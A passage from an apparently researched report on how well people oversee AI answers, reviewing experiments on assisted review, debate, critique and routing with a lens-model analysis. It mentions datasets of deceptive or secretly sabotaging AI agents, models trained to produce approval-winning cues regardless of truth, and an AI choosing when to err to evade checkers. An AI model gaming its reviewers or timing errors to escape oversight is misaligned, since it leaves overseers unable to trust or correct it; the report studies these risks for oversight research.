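| The person's contribution shrinks as the AI improves, unless they hold evidence it lacks | The part of Re that only the person's cues supply | The person's lead over successive AIs holds steady although both see the same evidence |

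In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Because people were this poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, assistance should help mostly where the AI is already right.

Help from similar models may fail because they tend to miss the same errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models check answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. Hiding the answer and making the model solve the problem again rarely helped, because 79% of the time it made the same error or a compatible one.

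Using a model from another developer may not help either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families read the same evidence and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, but some models were stricter than others. Given the same information, a strict model can reject good work while a lenient one accepts bad work, so low overlap between errors doesn't prove that a second model brings new evidence.

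Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer a better test. If a person and an AI checker have independent evidence and the person uses both perfectly, their squared discrimination scores add up:

d′² (person with checker) = d′² (person alone) + d′² (checker alone)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a checker with a d′ of 2.0 should reach 2.5 together. If they reach only 2.1, the shortfall comes from overlap between their judgments, poor use of the checker, or both. Combining the same two sets of ratings by a fixed rule would help separate these causes. The 2.5 figure holds only if the checker gives a graded score, because a pass or fail result discards information.

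Achievement does not measure overconfidence, so experimenters have to ask people for probabilities before and after assistance and compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. Wrong answers are the most informative. In *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident even in a model's wrong answers after researching them online.

The evidence on letting people freely override an AI is mixed. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data on online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. After seeing GPT-4o's answers, the workers were 85.1% accurate. A simulated rule that settled each disagreement using the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question reached 87.7%, and always copying GPT-4o would have given 88.4%.

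With Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Llama was right 79% of the time and unaided workers only 61% across both groups, so this result counts against the prediction. The rule did worse even though it used Llama's accuracy on each question, which nobody can measure without knowing the answer. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better because they could judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

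Under the formula for two sources, a person's contribution should shrink as the AI improves. Suppose the reviewer's evidence has a validity of 0.60 and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's. A perfect combination of the two then has a validity 0.08 higher than the AI alone when the AI's validity is 0.70, but only 0.01 higher when it is 0.90. The contribution shrinks less if the reviewer has evidence about a part of the truth that is unavailable to the AI, such as what the user wanted. If that evidence has a validity of 0.30, the combination improves on the weaker AI by 0.06 and on the stronger one by 0.05.

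A better AI may also weaken the reviewer's own skill. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that decide how much checking practice to pay for. While the AI checker works, the organisation with the best checker detects 99% of errors, compared with 87% for the organisation with the worst. But the organisation with the best checker stops paying for practice, so it detects only 22% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 75% for the organisation with the worst. These figures are simulated, but Gan and Gan also cite an observational study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change in patients or effort could also explain that fall.

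### Rare errors and the wrong score

Most of the research in the earlier sections scored people by average accuracy or correlation. Both measures can mislead when errors are rare but serious. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and 2% are wrong. That rate is realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

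The table compares three reviewers. The last column counts each wrongly rejected answer as 1 and each missed error as 20.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct answers rejected, of 9,800 | Accuracy | Achievement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | Undefined | 4,000 |
| Lenient | 100 | 98 | 98.0% | 0.49 | 2,098 |
| Strict | 160 | 490 | 94.7% | 0.43 | 1,290 |

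Of the three reviewers, the strict one catches the most errors but has the lowest accuracy, and lower achievement than the lenient one. The strict reviewer is the best choice whenever a missed error is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false rejection.

Counting successful overrides can mislead too. Suppose the strict reviewer is an AI checker, and a person decides what to do about the 650 answers it flags. Only 160 of the flags are correct, so a person who dismisses them all is right three times out of four and raises accuracy from 94.7% to 98%. These overrides improve on the AI by the test that Campagner and colleagues applied to clinicians, even though they let every error through.

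Experiments on oversight should therefore report both the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers rejected. Measuring the share of errors caught takes a lot of data when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, finding 100 natural errors means checking about 5,000 answers. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have verified. With 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in their example. However, this method measures only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

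People also judge differently when what they are looking for is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

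The students knew how rare the cancerous cells were, so some of their reluctance to call a cell cancerous was sensible. The same reluctance is too risky for an overseer looking for a dangerous answer, because they could miss it.

### Missing feedback and changing cues

Overseers seldom find out whether an AI's answer was right. When they do, they are likely to learn more about the bad answers they accepted, which may cause visible trouble later, than about the good answers they rejected, which usually leave no trace. The averages in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis may therefore overstate how accurately overseers judge, since most of the tasks it covered gave people a chance to learn.

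Planted errors can supply some of the missing feedback. Epping and colleagues found that workers on a medical image labeling platform missed fewer rare cases when half of the feedback images were positive, instead of the 20% in the real work.

A harder problem is that, unlike a patient's blood test, the cues in an AI model's answer can adapt to the people judging it. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if reviewers like answers with many supporting documents, training can produce well-documented answers whether or not they are right.

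In the two-cue example from the section on the lens model, the best weights were 0.3 for document support and 0.7 for a second AI's score, but the reviewer used 0.6 and 0.5. If training reduces the validity of document support from 0.3 to zero, predictability falls from 0.76 to 0.70, matching from 0.89 to 0.64, and achievement from 0.53 to 0.35. Consistency stays at 0.78 because the reviewer still uses the cues in the same way. A reviewer's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence of present accuracy if the model has had more training since.

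An AI that chose when to make errors would be even harder to oversee. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 9% of errors on average, but 79% when the checker fails after working for a long time.

### The case for critique and debate

Advocates of scalable oversight can reply that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his examples is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

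That agreement shows reliability, not accuracy. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and two that shared a mistaken preference would agree more often. In lens terms, Leike's argument requires cues that are easy to obtain, that predict the truth well (high Re), and that the reviewer weights roughly correctly (high G). An equation meets these conditions because anyone can check a solution by substituting it back in.

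In experiments by Jin and colleagues, checking an answer about a medical image mostly meant solving the problem again. The AI models did better with a narrower test. They identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This test overturned 24% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

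People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs it incorrectly. If each happens at most 10% of the time, up to 20% of false claims could go undetected, or 40 of the 200 errors in the earlier example.

Leike acknowledges that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to check, and that reviewing suspicious code without running it may be harder than rewriting it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, though much of his team's oversight research focused on them for a year. He adds that current methods depend on people still being able to understand what models produce.

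Another reply is that a critique can give the reviewer new evidence. A reviewer given only a verdict of "wrong" has to trust the AI, but they can check a critique saying that the date in the answer contradicts page 4 of a document. The contradiction is informative whoever points it out, so even the model under review could help expose its own mistakes. This is the best argument against the prediction that such help adds little.

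A critique helps only if it points to evidence that the reviewer missed, can verify, and weighs correctly. Critiques of right answers must also differ from critiques of wrong ones. If a critic can find a plausible flaw in every answer, the existence of a critique doesn't help the reviewer tell which answers are wrong. Leike cites an experiment in which critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, but that figure doesn't count false complaints. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics can invent problems. If 2% of answers are wrong, even a few false complaints per hundred answers would outnumber the real errors.

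In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models defend different answers and a person judges between them. Suppose one answer depends on an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The judge can't check them all, but the opposing model can identify which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the general idea as reducing a hard question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

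In lens terms, debate should raise predictability by revealing the most important cue, and matching by drawing the judge's attention to it. This requires at least one model to detect the flaw, so two copies with the same blind spot may never raise it. The judge must also be able to settle the final step. True arguments must persuade better than false ones; otherwise, the judge's sense of which side is more convincing will have no validity. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that a model can mislead with true statements by framing them selectively. The judge then sees accurate cues but gives them the wrong weights.

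Experiments have often compared debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. That adviser's verdict gives no indication of which answer is right, so it is easy for debate to do better. Someone overseeing an AI with a 2% error rate can be right 98% of the time by accepting every answer, and debate would have to improve on that by helping them catch the 2% that are wrong.

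## Experiments with AI-assisted overseers

To test whether people can oversee an AI with more expertise than they have, researchers need questions that are too hard for the participants but have known answers. They can then count how many of the AI's mistakes the participants catch with and without help.

### An early success and a second look at it

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people chat with a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, so the experiment produced synergy. Bowman and colleagues suggested that good questioning had helped, such as asking for specific facts or cross-examining the model about each option.

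Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a pattern that fits this explanation poorly. On MMLU, participants were significantly less likely to answer correctly when the conversation went beyond one exchange, and a replication found the same. The reanalysis suggests that participants used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

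That strategy can produce synergy even if the person has no skill at judging the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%, six points more than the model. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96%, a lead of only one point. In lens model terms, the person has a cue that the model lacks and knows when to use it, but the cue becomes redundant as the model learns the same facts.

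The evidence for this reading is indirect. People may have talked longest about the questions they found hardest, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. According to the reanalysis itself, the strategy also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY.

### Questions that participants couldn't already answer

Recchia's team then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help very little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of them. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

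In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for their answer, chatted with an OpenAI model, and then gave a new probability. (The model is identified as GPT-3.5 in the paper's method section but as GPT-4 in its introduction.) Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

Participants were right 55% of the time before chatting with the AI and 71% afterwards. The AI's original answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them. Of the 768 questions, the AI originally got 192 wrong, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. But the published averages imply that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the AI had got right. The 72 successes somewhat overstate participants' skill, because in 20 of them the AI switched to the correct answer during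 the chat. In 40 others, participants made real progress by getting the AI to contradict itself or by probing it from several angles. Catching contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims are consistent with each other.

The probabilities show both how much weight participants gave the AI and how well they told its good answers from its bad ones. For someone starting at 50%, the average shift would have led to 82% confidence in the AI's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong, so participants could tell the difference, but not well enough. Reading both arguments lowered the weight of advice, reducing the average shift from the equivalent of 83% to 74%. It also raised accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, with no clear loss on the others. This is promising, but the analysis was exploratory, and the overall difference between the groups (73% against 69%)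 was not significant.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list of suggested points did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. The list made participants less willing to accept correct answers but no more willing to reject wrong ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped more. In the first wave of 67 participants, the list significantly reduced accuracy. That effect disappeared in the second wave, where participants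 could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was four to six points with AI advice and twelve without it. Anyone who always copied GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread among assisted participants suggests that most of them followed it on most questions. The unaided group was too small to show whether the advice made good researchers worse, and it wasn't randomly chosen.

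Participants grew more confident in wrong answers during their research (see the previous section), even with the bonus for accuracy. They may have taken support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. This would be a failure of matching, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so confirming one of them is only weak evidence for the conclusion.

### Evidence without the verdict

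The Google DeepMind study that opened this report tested which parts of an AI's output keep it from improving people's accuracy. Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences about which their fact-checker was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. They divided online raters into ten groups of about 72 people and varied what each group saw. The assisted groups read warnings that the material could be misleading.

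| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong.

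Signal detection separates two reasons for this. Every rating counted as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a rater who was wrong about a sentence that the AI also got wrong had agreed with the AI. Unaided raters therefore agreed with it on 71.3% of the sentences it got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong, which gives a discrimination (d′) of 0.85. The figure was 1.18 with evidence alone and 0.95 with reasoning and verdicts. Response bias moved from −0.14 to −0.23 with evidence alone but to −0.60 with reasoning and verdicts, where a more negative figure means a stronger tendency to agree. The full output mostly made raters more agreeable, while the evidence made them better judges, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. (These values cover all sentences, so they aren't comparable with the 0.43 from the ten pooled datasets, which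 covers only disagreements.)

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, significantly reduced accuracy. By then, average unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Perhaps the more practised raters found the same evidence themselves, making the AI's help redundant, but Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

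### From one task to several

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because a search can often find the evidence. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI, and their main comparison uses 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low.

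In one condition, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their average accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the AI. People in the comparison group could still search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the total gain came from questions that participants could have answered correctly by copying the AI. When the AI's first answer was wrong, seeing a second gave participants a chance to find the correct one, but they still tended to settle on the first.

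Another condition, *subtask delegation*, split each question into parts. GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about, participants answered the rest, and the model assembled a final answer. The paper says this improved human accuracy, but its detailed results show accuracy of 26.3%, slightly below the comparison group. Results varied widely by type of question. On the 16 questions about long passages, the majority answer was right 62.5% of the time with delegation and 37.5% without it. On the 17 questions about deception, the majority answer was never right with delegation.

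The deception questions failed because of how the model divided them. It turned a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The participants may have answered their parts well, but their answers gave no information about deception. With so few questions of each type, the exact percentages mean little, but this failure is easy to understand and could happen in any system that lets an AI decide what its overseer looks at.

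### Eight datasets and 35,613 judgments

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test in the summer of 2026, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some raters decided whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others answered factual questions or judged which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters were recruited online and made 35,613 judgments. Three people answered each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

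One condition had no AI help. In the *top-N* condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not simply pick its top-ranked answer. In the third condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into parts, much as in the earlier study of subtask delegation, but was also instructed to explain how each part related to the overall question.

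Assistance made little difference to average human accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, and Gemini scored 63.4% according to the published figures.

The results differ when we separate the items by whether the model was right. Human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with top-N on the items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtask delegation on the items Gemini got wrong. The table shows these figures as shares of all items.

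| Items people got right, as a share of all items | Without help | With help | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N, Sonnet right | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |
| Top-N, Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% | −5.6 |
| Subtask delegation, Gemini right | 49.3% | 56.5% | +7.2 |
| Subtask delegation, Gemini wrong | 13.2% | 8.0% | −5.2 |

In the top-N case, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Unaided people got 36.7% of those right, so they could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items (0.347 × 0.367), or about 500. People with help got only 20.6% of them right, which reduced the share to 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206), or about 280. More than two-fifths of the possible corrections were lost. On the items Sonnet got right, which were 65.3% of the total, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. This added 4.8 points to overall accuracy and offset most of the 5.6-point loss.

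Top-N did more harm than good even if missing an AI error is only as bad as rejecting a correct answer. Subtask delegation did more good than harm if the two mistakes are equally bad, but it also did more harm than good if the human answer is final and missing an AI error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. The difference between the two mistakes matters for the robot instructions, where human accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with top-N and to 84.9% with subtask delegation, while it rose on safe plans.

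### How help made people resemble the model

Unaided people complemented the models because they made different mistakes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. Unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate than Gemini overall. In one group of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that they accepted. They also cleared 31 honest reports by a simulated share-trading agent that Sonnet had wrongly marked as deceptive, and made the opposite mistake twice.

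Assistance removed much of this independence. The published percentages imply that the correlation between human and Sonnet errors rose from 0.39 to 0.62 with top-N, and the correlation between human and Gemini errors rose from 0.41 to 0.68 with subtask delegation. By this measure, an assisted person was about as redundant as a second AI model. Redundancy therefore depends partly on how people receive advice. Two sources that start with different information can still make the same mistakes because one has read the other's conclusions.

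Shuffling the candidates and hiding their ranking did little to prevent this. In some cases, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the correct one was also on the list. Among raters who chose a listed answer in these cases, only 11% picked the correct one when judging deception and 16% when judging which reply a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Sonnet probably gave more convincing reasons for its preferred answer, although some of these items may have misled people even without its help.

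In one example, a share-trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager about the tip. The dataset labels the report as honest, and all three unaided raters agreed. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all called the report deceptive, though they were less confident in their answer than the unaided raters were in theirs.

Subtask delegation had a different weakness. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts before the rater saw them, so most raters reviewed its work instead of adding their own. Raters who had this help also reported higher confidence.

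The study's design limits how much of the change we can attribute to the assistance. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate rounds and have no record of random assignment, so the comparisons are observational. They also changed the method and the model together, so we cannot tell whether Gemini would have done better than Sonnet with top-N. They classified items by the answer each model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice raters saw.

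The last problem is clearest on 300 factual questions that usually require a web search. The models could search when answering alone but not when assisting people, and human accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points with top-N. Without these questions, top-N would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it. But they cannot explain the main result. Sonnet got fewer than 60 of them wrong, so they account for at most about a quarter of the lost corrections.

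Random assignment would still be a great improvement, because small differences in procedure can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues found that some of their early unaided data came from panels of about seven people per question instead of three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was until the team removed the extra data.

### Debate and critique with human judges

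In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped human judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In later studies by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. The benefit appears mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not, for example because only they can read the passage.

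These favourable studies compared debate with the weak alternative described in the previous section, an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with a more capable adviser, so the judges' accuracy fell as the adviser improved. Debate can therefore outperform this alternative more easily as AI advances.

A more realistic comparison is with an AI that argues for the answer it actually favours, a setup researchers call *open consultancy*. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that no known published test had shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had compared debate with open consultancy, using weaker AI models as the judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, helping when the overseen model was wrong but hurting when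 it was right. The two-sided arguments in Recchia's first experiment gave human judges a similar benefit when the AI was wrong.

Jain and colleagues included a one-round debate among their ten conditions, showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters and significantly below the 73.3% for evidence alone. Raters did not over-rely on the debate, but it also failed to help them when the fact-checker was right. They may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help. The model was not trained to argue both sides, so one that was better at debate might help more.

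In the study by Shi and colleagues, the top-N condition also gave raters a reason for each answer when a question had two possible answers, yet they usually followed the one Sonnet preferred. Unlike a debater, Sonnet had no incentive to make the best case for the other answer. Presenting both sides is of little use if only one is argued well. This may explain why the result differs from that of the 2026 experiment on false trust, in which explanations giving both sides helped people reject wrong answers.

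In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known human test of critique, using CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in AI-written code. People did better with its critiques than without them, but they did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Much of the research on AI advice has the same mixed result. A critic that reports more of the real problems also tends to invent more false ones. Jain and colleagues see this trade-off as one area where people might still contribute.

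Recchia's second experiment can also count as a test of a mild form of critique, since GPT-4 suggested where its own answer might be wrong. The suggestions didn't help, which is consistent with the prediction that assistance from the model under review adds little. But experts thought that at least one suggestion was likely to help on every question GPT-4 got wrong, so participants either did not follow up the useful suggestions or gave too little weight to what they found.

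### Measured and inferred components

None of the four recent papers fits the lens model's two regressions to its overseers' judgments. The papers measure some of the model's components indirectly, and others have to be inferred.

The evidence is strongest for misplaced trust, because all four studies compare how people respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Only Recchia's experiments recorded how much weight people gave the AI's answer, measured by how far each person's probability moved towards it, and they did not calculate what the best weight would have been. The error correlations reported by Shi and colleagues directly measure shared mistakes, but they can't show whether people and models relied on the same evidence or reached the same wrong answer in different ways.

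Consistency is the least understood, since none of the main comparisons showed the same person the same item twice. On the cultural questions, top-N raised the average individual's accuracy from 60.2% to 66.9%, but raised the accuracy of three-person votes only from 71.0% to 71.6%. This is indirect evidence that advice may make judgments more consistent, because a vote already cancels some of the random variation between raters, and the advice may have helped individuals largely by reducing that same variation. Some of the individual gain could also come from formatting problems, which were common in the unaided answers and which the team had to repair.

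AI help could also make judgments less consistent. Shi and colleagues describe a question about a Danish film director that Gemini answered correctly on its own. Under subtask delegation, its pre-filled answers varied between sessions, and three raters who started from different facts each ended with a different wrong name.

Recchia's second experiment comes closest to having the data for a full decomposition. Each participant gave probabilities for 48 questions before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after doing research. An analyst could use the first probability and GPT-4's answer as cues and the final probability as the judgment. With two cues and 48 cases, someone answering at random would appear to have a consistency of only about 0.2, so the regression would not overfit too much.

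Those cues would not include what participants found online, so that information would count toward residual agreement (C), along with any skill at knowing when to trust GPT-4. However, the participants recorded their screens, and researchers could use the recordings to list the evidence each person saw. They still could not recover how each person would have answered the same question a second time.

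## Changes that raise accuracy, and the fault each one repairs

People who give an AI's advice too little weight, or weigh it inconsistently, might do better if a fixed rule combined the advice with their own judgment. In this approach, called *mechanical combination*, the person and the AI judge each case separately, and the rule merges their answers. The rule can use the right weights and applies them the same way every time, but it doesn't make the person's own judgment any less noisy.

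### Averaging and weighting by confidence

Suppose the reviewer in the running example has a consistency of 0.80 and so achieves 0.48 alone. The table compares ways of adding the AI's verdict.

| How the final judgment is made | Achievement at ρ = 0.4 | Achievement at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer weighs the advice, with the best weights | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Fixed rule, equal weights | 0.73 | 0.65 |
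| Fixed rule, best weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Copying the AI | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both fixed rules beat a reviewer who decides how much weight to give the advice, because the reviewer's noise now affects only one of the two inputs. A plain average beats the AI only when the overlap is low. With the best weights, the rule never does worse than the AI, however strong the AI becomes, because it can reduce the reviewer's weight, and so their contribution, to almost nothing.

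Setting the weights requires past cases with known answers, and the weights can go out of date when developers retrain the AI. The person also gives up the final decision, so nobody can override the rule when an unusual fact about a case makes it inapplicable.

Fixed weights stay the same however confident the reviewer and the AI are about a particular case. A more flexible rule gives more weight to whichever is more confident. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before either assesses it. The reviewer is 90% sure that it is right (odds of 9 to 1), and the AI is 80% sure that it is wrong (4 to 1 against). If both are well calibrated and their errors are unrelated, the combined odds that the answer is right are 9 to 4, or 69%.

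In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this rule that also estimates how far the human and AI judgments overlap. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. On the most distorted images, a rule that used only the two answers was right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the rule also used both sides' confidence and corrected for the categories each side tended to confuse.

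A person and a network were often more accurate together than two people or two networks, because their judgments correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for the other pairs. This advantage held only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that a large gap in accuracy would remove it even if the correlation were zero.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with a simpler logistic regression. They tested it on a task in which neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, had to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models. When the regression ignored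 confidence, adding a neuroscientist no longer reliably improved the teams. On the distorted photographs, ignoring confidence did no harm, because the networks were highly confident about most images.

Yáñez and colleagues avoided the models that did best on this task because a person may have nothing to add to a far better model. Their result is good evidence for combining human and AI judgments when the two are about equally accurate, but it doesn't show that the method would still help with a much stronger AI.

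### Sending each case to the person or the AI

A rule can also select one of the two answers instead of blending them. In *routing*, the AI typically decides the cases where its confidence is above some threshold, and people decide the rest. The gain in accuracy over the AI alone is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the AI on those cases.

Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences and sent people the 280 on which it was least confident. A majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. Because these were only 15% of the sentences, using the raters' answers raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. Some of this further gain may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part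 again. In a later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% when more practised raters judged the sentences without assistance.

Shi and colleagues had much less success. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of the AI's confidence, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Better routing could have raised accuracy considerably, since a perfect router would have scored 78.0% on the full set of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

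The most likely reason for the difference is that, in the study by Jain and colleagues, low AI confidence was a better guide to when people would do better than the AI. They had trained their model for one task and measured its confidence by how consistently it gave the same verdict over up to 50 attempts. Shi and colleagues used general-purpose models on eight very different datasets, where low confidence did not always mean that people would do better. When no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed, people were right more often than Sonnet in disagreements on cultural questions (33 against 17) but less often on reasoning puzzles (11 against 17).

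The studies also set their thresholds differently. Jain and colleagues chose theirs on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates the measured gain, though a range of other thresholds also worked. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on separate items pooled across datasets. One of these rules always chose Gemini's answer, so it was wrong on all 418 test items that only the people got right.

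The two results are closer than their headline figures. The average of −0.3 compares each configuration with whichever source was more accurate on that dataset, and an overseer might not know in advance which source that would be. Across all 3,163 test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. On the 240 test questions that required a web search, the task most like fact-checking, the rule raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%.

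Routing takes little human time, because people judge only a minority of cases, but it leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and no person reviewed about 125 of them because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. The problem was worst on the safety and deception datasets, where oversight matters most. On those datasets, three of the routing methods that Shi and colleagues tested all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made, compared with 3–4% on the other datasets. On unsafe household tasks, one rule missed 39 corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. With a much stronger AI, routing would help only if people were still better on some group of cases and the rule could identify that group.

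### Using a second person instead of advice

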